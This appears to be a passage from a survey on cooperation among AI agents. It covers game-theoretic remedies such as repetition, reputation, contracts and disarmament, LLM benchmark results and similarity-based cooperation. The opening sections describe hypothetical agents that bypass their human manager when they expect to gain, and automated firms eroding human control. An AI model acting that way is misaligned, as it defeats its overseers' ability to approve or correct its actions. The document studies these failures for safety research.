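Agent 1 does better by launching, whether Agent 2 launches or waits. Agent 2 can work this out, and its best reply is to launch too. So both bypass the manager, although each expects to do better if both wait. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

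These two agents have the same principal and the same goal, and disagree only about which campaign is any good. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example with two principals, in which two nations' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system would wait for approval if it were alone. If both wait, the nations coordinate and get 6 each. If both act, they get 3 each. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching the other, so it may act just because it expects the other to.

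Corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. But even a small extra value from combining the actions can break this result. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, which is inside the range where it waits. If the two actions together bring an extra 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 once the other agent has acted, and it stops waiting.

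The agents in the advertising example started close to the limit, at 0.48 out of 0.5, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the two values. The more important limitation is that these agents wait only when they expect to gain by it. An agent with a firm rule against bypassing its overseer would wait regardless of what the other agent did. The result is therefore a reason not to rely on an agent's uncertainty alone to keep it corrigible.

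### Would loyal assistants solve the problem?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether people need to work now on any problems that remain after each agent is aligned with its principal, or could leave them to aligned AI systems. Andrew Critch and David Krueger raised the issue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They classified research by the number of people delegating and the number of AI systems they delegate to, and questioned whether studying one person with one system was enough.

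In the March 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells a story about what might go wrong. Companies start to use software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another too quickly for people to follow. In one version, countries that regulate them strictly have to relax their rules or lose importance. Eventually the companies use up things that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

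Critch also tells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, with the same ending. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. In the story, competition to produce keeps the process going, so aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not stop it. Critch thinks society will probably need both aligned systems and less competitive pressure.

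Critics reply that the companies in this story aren't aligned. If an automated company really served its shareholders, it would warn them well before the drinking water ran out, and would work as hard to protect the supply as it did to build factories. Capable and loyal assistants could help their principals foresee such traps, negotiate agreements to avoid them, and set up institutions to enforce those agreements. They could also help design more cooperative AI. On this view, a few powerful governments with honest AI advisers would have the means and the motive to prevent a disaster that would kill their own leaders.

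The critics also doubt that decent companies would quickly lose out to competitors. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people's needs. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, this company will have grown about 6,900-fold, so it will be behind them but still enormous.

Defenders of the story answer that alignment is a matter of degree. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what people value and the losses compounded, a million decisions would leave practically nothing. They also think the principals themselves may loosen control. A company's board might tell its AI chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down, while wishing every other board would keep theirs. Critics consider it a standard case of misalignment when an AI drifts away from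 what its board really wants, even if the board approves each step. The two sides partly disagree about what "aligned" means.

But the two sides also disagree about what will happen. Those who side with Critch must assume that competition will gradually reduce human control faster than principals can agree to limit that competition, even with good advice. Their critics must assume that the assistants will be good at forecasting and bargaining, that their principals will listen, and that few enough parties are involved to reach a deal and enforce it. They must also assume that the assistants will arrive in time. If companies and governments make the most dangerous choices while still developing AI, people will have to solve those problems with less help.

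The critics' case also requires the assistants to stay aligned once they start dealing with others. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir imagines a nearly aligned agent meeting a more successful one that produces more energy but damages the environment. The first agent takes the second for an expert, copies it and becomes less aligned, even though its developer hasn't changed it.

Hammond and colleagues accept that AI could help settle conflicts by finding new compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. But they point out that the selfish motives behind a conflict also give each side a reason to use AI to gain an advantage. They compare advanced AI systems to adults, who may be able to stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

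### Agents trained as if they were alone

A capable assistant may not be good at cooperating. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers usually build each AI system as if it were alone in the world. They train it on data that doesn't react to it, expect the world to look much the same after release, and treat other agents as things to predict. But once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response.

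In one example, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to get tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to what looks like high demand. Although each system does what its developers asked, hundreds of people can't get dinner that evening, while fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a more intelligent system could predict how everyone else will react. There is no past data on how people behave in a world that contains the new system. People who know that the system is predicting them may change their plans. There are also far too many possible combinations of responses to work through. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that correct predictions wouldn't give a system the right to decide for everyone, since people need to be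 able to challenge decisions that affect them.

As a remedy, they propose testing AI systems among others that adapt to them, and designing the surrounding institutions along with the systems. They don't expect competition alone to weed out uncooperative agents, because that usually depends on dealing repeatedly with partners you can identify.

This argument relies on theory and examples and doesn't compare agents trained alone with agents trained among others. It may also exaggerate how solitary current models' training is, since language models learn from a vast amount of writing about how people bargain and keep promises, though reading about bargaining is different from facing someone who adapts to you. It seems reasonable to conclude that agents won't automatically become skilled at cooperating as they become skilled at other tasks, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim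 that they are "unlikely to be cooperative".

Even assistants that are excellent negotiators could get stuck, as the two self-driving cars show. Both cars could work out that tossing a coin for the autobahn gives each passenger 4 on average, compared with 3 without the toss. But suppose your car loses. You get 2 if it keeps the deal and 3 if it takes the autobahn anyway, so a car that is perfectly loyal to you will break the deal. The other car can predict this. The coin toss therefore works only if the cars can ensure that the loser will accept the result.

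## What carries over from people: repetition, reputation, contracts and disarmament

People hold each other to deals like the cars' coin toss by meeting the same partners again, warning others about cheats and signing contracts. Sometimes they also give up dangerous options in advance, as states do when they disarm. AI agents could use all of these methods, but some depend on things that software mostly lacks.

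### Meeting again

If two players expect to meet again, one who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. How much that loss matters depends on how much the player cares about the future, which game theorists measure with a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away counts γ² times as much. You can also read γ as the chance that there will be another round.

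Suppose your partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. If you always cooperate, you get 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

If you defect now, you get 4 in this round and 1 in every later one:

4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + γ, or

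γ ≥ 1/3.

So two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one in three. The threat to defect forever is credible, since defecting is your best reply to a partner who will always defect. Cooperation is harder to sustain when its benefit is smaller. If mutual cooperation gave each player 2 instead of 3, the chance of another round would have to be at least two in three.

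Repetition can also give the cars a reason to obey their coin toss. If they meet every morning, a car that loses the toss and takes the autobahn anyway gains 1 today. But if the cars then stop tossing coins, each passenger gets 3 a day instead of an average of 4. The loser does at least as well by keeping the deal if γ is at least 1/2.

This works only if the players don't know which round is the last. Two agents with exactly ten exchanges to complete have no reason to cooperate in the tenth. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. Many jobs for AI agents have a fixed end like this, but agents that trade all day may meet thousands of times, which makes γ very high.

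Repetition can also sustain many outcomes besides steady cooperation. The folk theorem, a family of results, covers any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce. If each player gets more than the others could hold it to by acting together against it, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those payoffs, provided γ is high enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can guarantee itself 1, one equilibrium has both players cooperating except in every fourth round, when the first defects and the second still cooperates. The first averages 3.25 and the second 2.25, both above 1, and with a γ of 0.8 neither gains by breaking the pattern.

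### Being known

People also cooperate with partners they may never meet again, because future partners may hear how they behaved. Heller and Mohlin note that long-distance merchants once had to solve the problem of cooperating with such partners, and people who deal with strangers online still do. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that how far cooperation extends depends on who meets whom, what they know about one another, and which rewards and punishments they can use.

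Whether cooperation is stable also depends on how fast news of a defection spreads. Suppose a defector can cheat a new partner in each of d rounds before everyone hears about it and starts to defect in return. The defector gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later one, so cooperation is stable only if γ^d ≥ 1/3. If the news takes one round to spread, γ must be at least 1/3. If it takes five rounds, γ must be at least about 0.80, and if it takes ten, about 0.90.

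In *Maximal Cooperation in Repeated Games on Social Networks* (2015), Moon and Conitzer studied a model in which news of a defection spreads gradually through a network. They proved that there is always one largest group of players who can keep cooperating forever, and found an efficient way to identify it. On random networks, this group went suddenly from everyone to no one as γ or the value of cooperation fell. One likely reason is that each player who drops out leaves its neighbours with less cooperation to lose, so they become more likely to drop out too. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that repetition is a rather brittle solution. A market of AI agents could work well for years and then collapse after a small change, such as a slightly higher turnover of partners.

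Linking several games can help sustain cooperation. Moon (2018) explains in *Essays on Identification and Promotion of Game-Theoretic Cooperation* that a player may have too little reason to cooperate in one game but more than enough in another. If defecting in either game ends cooperation in both, the second can make up for the first. Two companies' agents that share delivery routes and also trade data could link the two activities in this way.

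AI agents should be good at spreading reputations, since thousands of them could check a shared record in an instant. But a bad record hurts an agent only if it stays with that agent. People usually keep the same face and legal name for life, but an AI agent's operator can wipe its memory, start a fresh copy or open a new account. Suppose opening a new account reduces an agent's payoff by c points and gives it a clean record. An agent that defects in every round and replaces its account each time gets at least 4 − c per round, compared with 3 for cooperating. If c is less than 1, cooperation isn't stable however high γ is. Partners could protect themselves by distrusting all new accounts, but that would also hurt honest newcomers.

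It's also unclear what the record of an AI agent should describe. After a developer updates the model, an account's past behaviour may be a poor guide to its future behaviour. Thousands of accounts may also run the same model, so that people can learn something about all of them from the record of one. The most durable record would probably be attached to the principal, who can't be copied or reset and can be held liable. But Hadfield and Koh found that the registration systems needed to connect agents to their principals are still missing.

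### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that players can allow to act for them, under rules that everyone knows in advance. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If your partner delegates, you get 3 by delegating too, and at most 1 by acting for yourself. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, as you would have done yourself. So delegating is never worse than acting for yourself. Delegating may also suit software better than people, who often dislike handing over decisions.

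Contracts work by changing the payoffs. Suppose two players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. A lone defector then gets 4 − 2 = 2, and the player it cheated gets 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperation is now the dominant action, because it gets you 3 instead of 2 if your partner cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if your partner defects.

Both players have to accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier proof that players can't reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each promises payments unilaterally. A contract also requires something of value that one side can transfer to the other, and someone who can make a defector pay. For AI agents, a trusted program could hold each side's deposit before the game starts. Nobody would then need to find the defector afterwards, which matters if an agent can disappear as easily as it can open a new account.

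### Giving up options in turns

Some games happen only once, with stakes too high for any deposit to cover. Conitzer and Oesterheld's example is nuclear war. Players can prepare by giving up some options beforehand, but this doesn't work if only one player does it. If you give up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, your partner can still defect and get 4. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that a commitment by one player alone can lead both to cooperate in this game only if it depends on what the other player does.

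Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, let the players take turns. Each gives up some options, the other checks that they are really gone, and then it is the other's turn. Either player can stop the process at any point, and they then play the game with whatever options remain. The paper's first example adds a third action, called Painful, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game is the same for both players, so the table shows only your own payoff:

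| Your action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Painful** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without disarmament, both players defect and get 1. If you give up defecting first, and your partner then stops the process and defects, your best reply is to play Painful, which leaves both of you with 0.5. Your partner therefore does better to give up defecting too. Cooperating then beats Painful whatever the other player does, so you both cooperate and get 3. This works because you keep a way to retaliate until your partner has disarmed.

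The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such action, so giving up defection all at once fails. Deng and Conitzer's solution is to give it up gradually, by limiting how likely each player is to defect. Both players will still defect as often as their limits allow. If your limit is p and your partner's is q, your expected payoff is 3 + p − 3q. Suppose you take turns to halve your limits:

| Your limit | Partner's limit | Your payoff if you stop here | Partner's payoff if you stop here |
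|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 25% | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both players get closer and closer to 3 by carrying on, and neither can get that much by stopping. Bigger cuts can fail because if you went straight from 100% to 25%, your partner could stop there and get 3.25, which is more than 3.

As with repetition, the players must not know which step is the last, because whoever has to take it would gain by refusing. Deng and Conitzer suggest ending disarmament at random, with a small chance after each step. For players who halve their limits, this works if the chance is at most one in three.

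Deng and Conitzer prove that two players can, by gradually limiting their own actions, reach any feasible payoffs that are better than what each could guarantee itself. This is a kind of folk theorem for a game played only once. If the players can only remove whole actions, deciding whether they can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. In *Disarmament Games with Resources* (2018), Deng and Conitzer extend the model to resources such as weapons, which players can often give up a part at a time. They show that gradual disarmament then works for any number of players, and that halving the remaining error takes only a fixed number of extra steps.

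It is hard to imagine how a person could prove that they will defect with a probability of at most 25%. Deng and Conitzer suggest tying the choice to something random that both sides can see, such as the weather. Software makes such a proof easier. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that two developers could take turns adding lines of code that rule out certain probabilities. For an agent built on a language model, this code could go in the ordinary software around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain payments. The other side could then check the filter without understanding the model.

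The other side would still need to know that this code will be the code that runs, and that no unrestricted copy exists elsewhere. Restoring an old version of a program is much easier than rebuilding a missile. Deng and Conitzer leave hidden violations and rearming to future work.

Some promises can also be checked afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes a promise not to take a certain action as perhaps the simplest kind to verify once the game is over, since others can see whether the agent took it. A single game can't show whether an agent kept to a 25% limit, however. Of these two promises, only the limit helps in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is hard to check without access to the code or to a shared source of randomness.

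### Testing the remedies on language models

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same language models. It covers six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played four games:

- **The Prisoner's Dilemma**, with 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects.
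- **The Traveler's Dilemma**, with claims from 2 to 5.
- **A trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. Neither sees the other's choice first.
- **A public goods game**, in which three players each keep a point or put it into a pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally.

The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points. They used neutral labels for the actions and left out the names of the games to make the models less likely to repeat textbook answers. They tested nearly every combination of models in every game, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

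In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 0.8 and each model saw the last three rounds. With this version's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, grim trigger needs a γ of only 1/2, so cooperation should have been easy to sustain. In the reputation games, each model met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. In one version, it also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, so it could tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment. In the mediator and contract games, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the models voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

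Tewolde and colleagues put all the payoffs on a common scale, where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate fully:

| Remedy | Average score | Score after selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
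| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a remedy, the five newer models defected almost all the time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Of the remedies, contracts did best on average and reputation did worst. The gap between mediators and repetition is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so their order could easily change with other games or models.

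#### Changing partners

The drop from 0.59 to 0.32 or less when partners change is bad news for open markets, where agents will often meet strangers. But the drop varied widely between games. With the partner's record available, the models got about two-thirds of the possible gain in the trust game and almost none in the Traveler's Dilemma, where they averaged 2.1 on a scale from 2 to 5. Except for the two Gemini models, they undercut their partner in the Traveler's Dilemma and kept their point in the public goods game in 50% to 100% of first rounds, which made many records bad from the start.

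The models also made poor use of the records. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. If real markets worked like this, an agent with a good record would do better to discard it and open a new account.

Knowing more about the past made matters slightly worse. So did a higher chance of future rounds, which in theory should strengthen the reason to cooperate. These models probably weren't weighing future losses against present gains as the theory assumes. People may not share this difficulty. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment suggesting that people tend to give more when the return comes from a third person than when it comes from the person they helped.

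#### Selection for payoff

For the last column of the table, the researchers simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned more. All six models started equally common, and over 1,000 steps the share of each grew or shrank with its payoff. This removed what little cooperation there was when no remedy was in place, but led to almost complete cooperation with repetition, mediators or contracts. Even in the Traveler's Dilemma, where selection normally pushes claims to the minimum, the average payoff rose to 5, the most that both players can get at once.

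This is the most encouraging result in the study because it means competition can favour cooperative agents if the rules are right. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so their cooperation didn't depend on a kindness that competition might weaken. However, the simulation included only six existing models, none of them built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave specially designed agents to later work.

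#### What the contracts needed

The models were good at writing contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models' proposals did this only 50% to 67% of the time, but the group adopted only one proposal, so one good one was often enough.

Contracts can also move points from one agent to another. The version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude scored only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts, though this mostly disappeared after selection. A person whose agent signs generous contracts might prefer a less cooperative agent.

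More importantly, the experiment enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rules automatically. Real agents would need an institution to do this. The score of 0.80 is best read as what these models could achieve if enforcement were already solved.

### Too many equilibria

None of these remedies removes the bad outcome. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four can support cooperation in equilibrium, but point out that it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players always defecting is an equilibrium for any γ. In a disarmament game, nobody disarming is always an equilibrium. Deng and Conitzer think that players will probably choose a better equilibrium if they can find one.

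In ordinary two-player games, finding an equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Finding any equilibrium, whatever its payoff, is easier, though still difficult in the worst case, and it is easier still in repeated two-player games. But an easy method may well find mutual defection, since that is often the simplest equilibrium to describe.

Agents that learn by trial and error usually end up defecting too. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments from 1996 onwards in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in repeated games, even though cooperative equilibria existed. This can happen because both agents act more or less at random early in training. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 per round and defecting earns 2.5, so both learn to defect. Cooperating is better only if the partner rewards it later, and a partner that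 is still acting at random doesn't. By the time either agent could learn to reward cooperation, the other may have stopped cooperating. Some newer algorithms are designed to avoid this by accounting for how the other agent will learn.

Two agents that both want to cooperate can still fail if their strategies come from different good equilibria. In one kind of equilibrium, for example, both players cooperate except in every fourth round, when one of them defects. Suppose each agent expects to be the one that defects, and plans to punish any other defection by defecting forever. They cooperate for three rounds. In the fourth, both defect, and each sees the other break what it took to be the rules. From then on both defect, and each gets 1 per round.

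Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this kind of failure normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They argue that researchers usually test learning algorithms in games with one cooperative outcome that everyone can accept, while many real situations have several that favour different sides. They found that algorithms designed to produce cooperation often failed in games with several such outcomes.

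People often settle such questions by custom or by talking. AI agents can also talk, so they could agree on a pattern before they start. In CoopEval, the vote coordinated the models by leaving them a single mediator or contract to accept or reject. Tewolde and colleagues chose a vote partly because the models would have struggled to settle on the same option from a list of similar proposals. Repetition and reputation had no such stage, which may partly explain why they did worse.

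A vote works only if the agents accept its result, and when they want different outcomes, each has a reason to hold out. Stastny and colleagues suggest building agents that can adapt to more than one norm. If two agents both expected to be the favoured player, one could then accept the other role. But if an agent is known to give way, its partners will do better by never giving way themselves. An agent that never gives way can't be exploited in this way, but when two such agents meet, each gets 1.

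## Why an agent might cooperate with its copy

Repetition, contracts and disarmament all work by changing the game. But an agent may have a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself even in a single, unchanged Prisoner's Dilemma. A copy is an agent that runs the same decision procedure. If both have the same information and neither chooses at random, they will make the same choice, so neither can defect alone. They will get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect.

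The usual argument for defecting still applies, however. Whether the copy cooperates or defects, your agent gets 1 more by defecting. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about whether this argument or the one for cooperating is right.

### Hofstadter's letter

In a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter described an experiment on twenty friends. Each friend chose a single move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to play in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each game, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the other player got nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. They couldn't consult one another, and Hofstadter asked them to think only of their own winnings.

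Hofstadter hoped they would reason that everyone was rational and faced the same problem. If reasoning alone decides the answer, everyone will reach the same one, just as two children dividing 507 by 13 on opposite sides of the country will both get 39. So either everyone chooses C or everyone chooses D, and they all do better if everyone chooses C. Hofstadter called players who think like this superrational.

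Few of Hofstadter's friends cooperated. Of the first seven whose replies he gives, five defected, and one of the two cooperators decided by tossing a coin. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the question but could find no justification for cooperating, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

Hofstadter's argument may show that perfect reasoners would all make the same choice, but if the argument for defecting is correct, they would all defect. To conclude that they would cooperate, you also have to accept that a rational player should compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. The friends were also far from being copies of one another. They split five to two, so one friend's choice was weak evidence of another's.

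### Evidence and causes

The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Yet people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000.

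Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Defecting corresponds to taking both boxes, and the opponent's choice corresponds to the prediction. Two theories of rational choice lead to opposite choices in both problems.

Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected payoff, counting the act as evidence of what others will choose. If your agent cooperates, that is evidence that its copy cooperates too, and your agent gets 3; if it defects, the copy also defects, and it gets 1. So under EDT, your agent should cooperate.

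Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent weighs only what its choice causes. Your agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, so the chance that the copy cooperates is a fixed number, x. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3x, and defecting has 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x, which is higher by 1 whatever x is.

Two copies that follow CDT therefore get 1 each, while two that follow EDT get 3 each. Supporters of EDT take this as evidence for their theory. Defenders of CDT reply that each defector did as well as it could, given what its copy was doing, and that some situations reward irrationality.

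Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a third position. An agent following it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. Two copies run the same procedure, so its output determines both choices, and the agent cooperates. The agent ignores correlations that don't come from a shared procedure, while an agent following EDT counts any correlation that remains once it has considered everything it knows.

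These theories rarely differ on what people should do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because one person's choice seldom reveals much about another's. There is some evidence that when it does, people treat their own choice as a sign of what the other person will do. Several studies have found that people cooperate more with those who resemble them. But researchers who compared people's choices in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma found a strong link between the two in some experiments and none in others.

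Interacting with a copy is ordinary for software. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may use copies of the same agent to act for them. Kundu and colleagues add that users have good reason to choose one of the few most capable models. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes and fall for the same attacks. Most of these agents are only near-copies, however, so we need to know how similar two agents must be before the argument for cooperating applies.

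### How similar is similar enough?

Whether your agent should cooperate with a similar agent depends on what "similar" means. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice as yours with probability p, whichever option yours picks. If your agent cooperates, it gets 3 with probability p and otherwise 0. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability p and otherwise 4.

You could instead start from what both agents were going to do, and let b be the chance that the other agent changes its choice when yours does. Otherwise the other agent stays put. If both were going to defect, your agent gets 1 by sticking to that, and 3 with probability b by switching. The table compares the two readings for an agent that follows EDT:

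| Meaning of similarity | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p: both choose alike** | 3p | 4 − 3p | p > 2/3 |
| **b: the other switches too, starting from mutual defection** | 3b | 1 | b > 1/3 |
| **b: the other switches too, starting from mutual cooperation** | 3 | 4 − 3b | b > 1/3 |

If someone tells an agent that its opponent is "60% similar", the agent should defect if 60% is the value of p and cooperate if it is the value of b.

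When the similarity fails, the other agent does the opposite of what yours does on the p reading, but does what it would have done anyway on the b reading. On both readings, cooperating is better when there is a difference of more than 1/3 between the other agent's chance of cooperating if yours cooperates and its chance if yours defects. On the p reading, these chances are p and 1 − p, so the difference is 2p − 1. On the b reading, the difference is b. A p of 2/3 and a b of 1/3 therefore describe equally strong connections, and a p of 1/2 means no connection.

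This also means a high rate of agreement can be worthless as evidence that two agents are similar in the relevant sense. Suppose two unrelated agents each defect 98% of the time. They will make the same choice about 96% of the time, but the chance that one cooperates is 2% whatever the other does, so neither gains anything by cooperating. To test for the relevant similarity, you would have to see whether the agents' choices change together.

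Less similarity is enough to justify cooperation when mutual cooperation is worth more. If the payoff were 10 for mutual cooperation and 11 for defecting alone, with the other payoffs unchanged, the thresholds would fall to 1/10 for b and 0.55 for p.

### An equilibrium for similar agents

Kundu and colleagues build the second reading into a new kind of equilibrium. It applies to symmetric games, in which every player has the same options and payoffs. In a similarity equilibrium, everyone uses the same strategy, and no player gains by changing it when each other player makes the same change with probability b. For two players, a strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative t,

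payoff(s against s) ≥ b × payoff(t against t) + (1 − b) × payoff(t against s).

When b is 0, the other players keep their strategies if one player switches, so a similarity equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, everyone switches together, so the players choose whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only similarity equilibrium when b is below 1/3, and mutual cooperation is the only one when b is above 1/3. Repetition and contracts make cooperation possible but leave mutual defection as an equilibrium, whereas enough similarity rules it out.

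Similarity can also remove the worst outcome in the quality-choice game, where Kundu and colleagues' results for the Traveler's Dilemma apply. If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10 if its partner stays at 7 and 8 if its partner also drops. If b is the probability that its partner also drops, its expected payoff is 10 − 2b, so it gains nothing by dropping when b is at least 1/2. When b is above 2/3, choosing 7 is the only similarity equilibrium.

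This weakens the most worrying version of the argument about nearly aligned agents. Two agents are most likely to share the flaw behind the collapse if one developer trained them in the same way, but that would also make them near-copies. Their similarity could then stop them from undercutting each other if they took it into account, as EDT recommends, but not if they followed CDT.

#### Where the theory gives no answer

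At intermediate levels of similarity, there may be no equilibrium. If b is 0.3 in the quality-choice game and both agents are at 7, an agent that drops to 6 expects 9.4 instead of 9, because its partner will probably stay at 7. If both are at 0, an agent that switches to 7 expects 2.7 instead of 2, because it has a 30% chance of a payoff of 9. The levels in between aren't stable either, nor is any random mix of levels. With qualities from 0 to 7, the range without an equilibrium runs from a b of 2/9 to a b of 1/2. In the fine-grained version with 700 steps, it begins at about 0.003, so even a very slight similarity would make the worst outcome unstable, but the agents would need far more similarity to make the best outcome stable.

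Kundu and colleagues also construct a game resembling rock-paper-scissors that has no similarity equilibrium for any b between 0 and 1. They use the concept mainly to describe how language models reason when told that they resemble another player, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent should reason this way.

#### Larger groups

Where an equilibrium does exist, Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how bad it can be. Let R be the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs, and let n be the number of players. If every pair is equally similar, each player's payoff is at most

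R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

below what it would get from the best shared strategy. With two players and a b of 0.9, the limit is a tenth of the range. With ten players it is 61% of the range, because the formula treats the other nine as switching independently, and the chance that all of them do so is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

This is a worst case, and the loss is often zero. In a public goods game where the pot grows by half, full cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium if b is above 1/2 with three players, or above about 0.63 with ten. The threshold never rises above 2/3, however many players there are. Copies of one model might also switch together instead of independently, which would make large groups less of a problem than the formula implies.

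Even exact copies have trouble with tasks that require them to do different things. The two self-driving cars, for example, do best if only one takes the autobahn. If nothing distinguishes the cars, they can only choose at random, independently of each other, so they will sometimes pick the same road.

In this theory, someone has to supply b. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) develops a related theory in which agents infer their similarity from their past behavior, either with each other or against the same opponents.

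### Designing agents that respond to similarity

You can avoid the dispute between EDT and CDT by asking what the people who design the agents should do. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study a game in which two principals each submit a policy, which is a rule that tells an agent how to act. Before acting, each agent sees a number, perhaps supplied by a trusted third party, that measures how different the two policies are.

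In the simplest version, each principal picks a threshold for its agent. Each agent then sees a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold. If both principals pick a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so neither agent sees a number above 1 and both always cooperate.

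Now suppose you lower your threshold to 0.9. The gap is 0.1, so your agent cooperates 80% of the time and the other agent 90%. Your agent gains 0.2 by defecting more often, but loses 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 because the other agent cooperates less. Your expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Lowering your threshold further reduces your payoff more, and raising it above 1 gains you nothing, so setting both thresholds to 1 is a Nash equilibrium.

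This works even if neither principal accepts EDT. Lowering your threshold causes the other agent to see a bigger number and so defect more often. If the other principal's threshold is 1, then even a principal who follows CDT would keep their own at 1.

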